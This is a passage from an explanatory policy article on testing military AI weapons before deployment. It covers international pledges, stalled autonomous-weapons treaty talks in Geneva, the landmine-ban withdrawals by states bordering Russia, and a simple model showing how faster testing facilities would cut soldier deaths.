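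It may still help officials in careful states, who can cite their own government's promise when someone wants to skip a test. That depends on whether the leading sponsor appears committed to it. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a separate plan at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and Hiebert lists the United States, China, Russia and Israel among those that declined.

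A treaty would bind states more firmly. About two-thirds of the 45 states whose views the UN Secretary-General collected in 2024 wanted a new binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Russia saw "no convincing grounds" for new limits, and the United States and Israel considered existing law sufficient. Talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have gone on for more than a decade. The latest round involved 128 states, and its mandate ended in September 2026. A review conference in November was due to decide what to do with the draft text.

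The convention works by consensus, so any of the large military powers can block an agreement, and any new protocol would bind only the states that accept it. The draft rules mainly cover human control and which weapons to forbid. A treaty on testing would be even harder to police, because other states can't see when a state skips trials.

How much a state gained by breaking a rule would depend on the weapon. A state that broke a ban on a useful weapon would have an advantage over states that obeyed it. A state that only skipped trials might get the weapon months earlier and suffer most of the accidents itself.

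Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all democracies, joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines largely to protect civilians. They kept to the ban for years even though neighbouring Russia never joined. In 2025 all five decided to leave for their own defence, citing the danger from Russia. The rising chance of an invasion led them to give up the ban, which Russia's lower standard alone had not done.

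States can speed up testing without anyone else's agreement, and a state that does so is better off whatever its rivals do. The House Armed Services Committee, for example, has proposed a central repository of US test facilities, including those of universities and companies, and regional hubs where the military could use them.

In the calculation of testing times, better facilities could double *k*, the rate at which testing removes risk, from 0.2 to 0.4 a month. A government that weighs all its soldiers' deaths equally would then test for 5.2 months instead of 6.9 and lose 77 soldiers instead of 119. The government that fielded its weapon untested because delay did so much strategic harm would do best to test for about 1.7 months, which would cut deaths from failures from 200 to 100.

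Doubling the rate would take more ranges, more simulated enemies and more people who can find faults in learned software. Some of that expertise was in the office that the Pentagon has been cutting. The Pentagon claimed that the 2025 staff cut would save $300 million a year, about 0.03% of the trillion-dollar defence budget requested for 2027.
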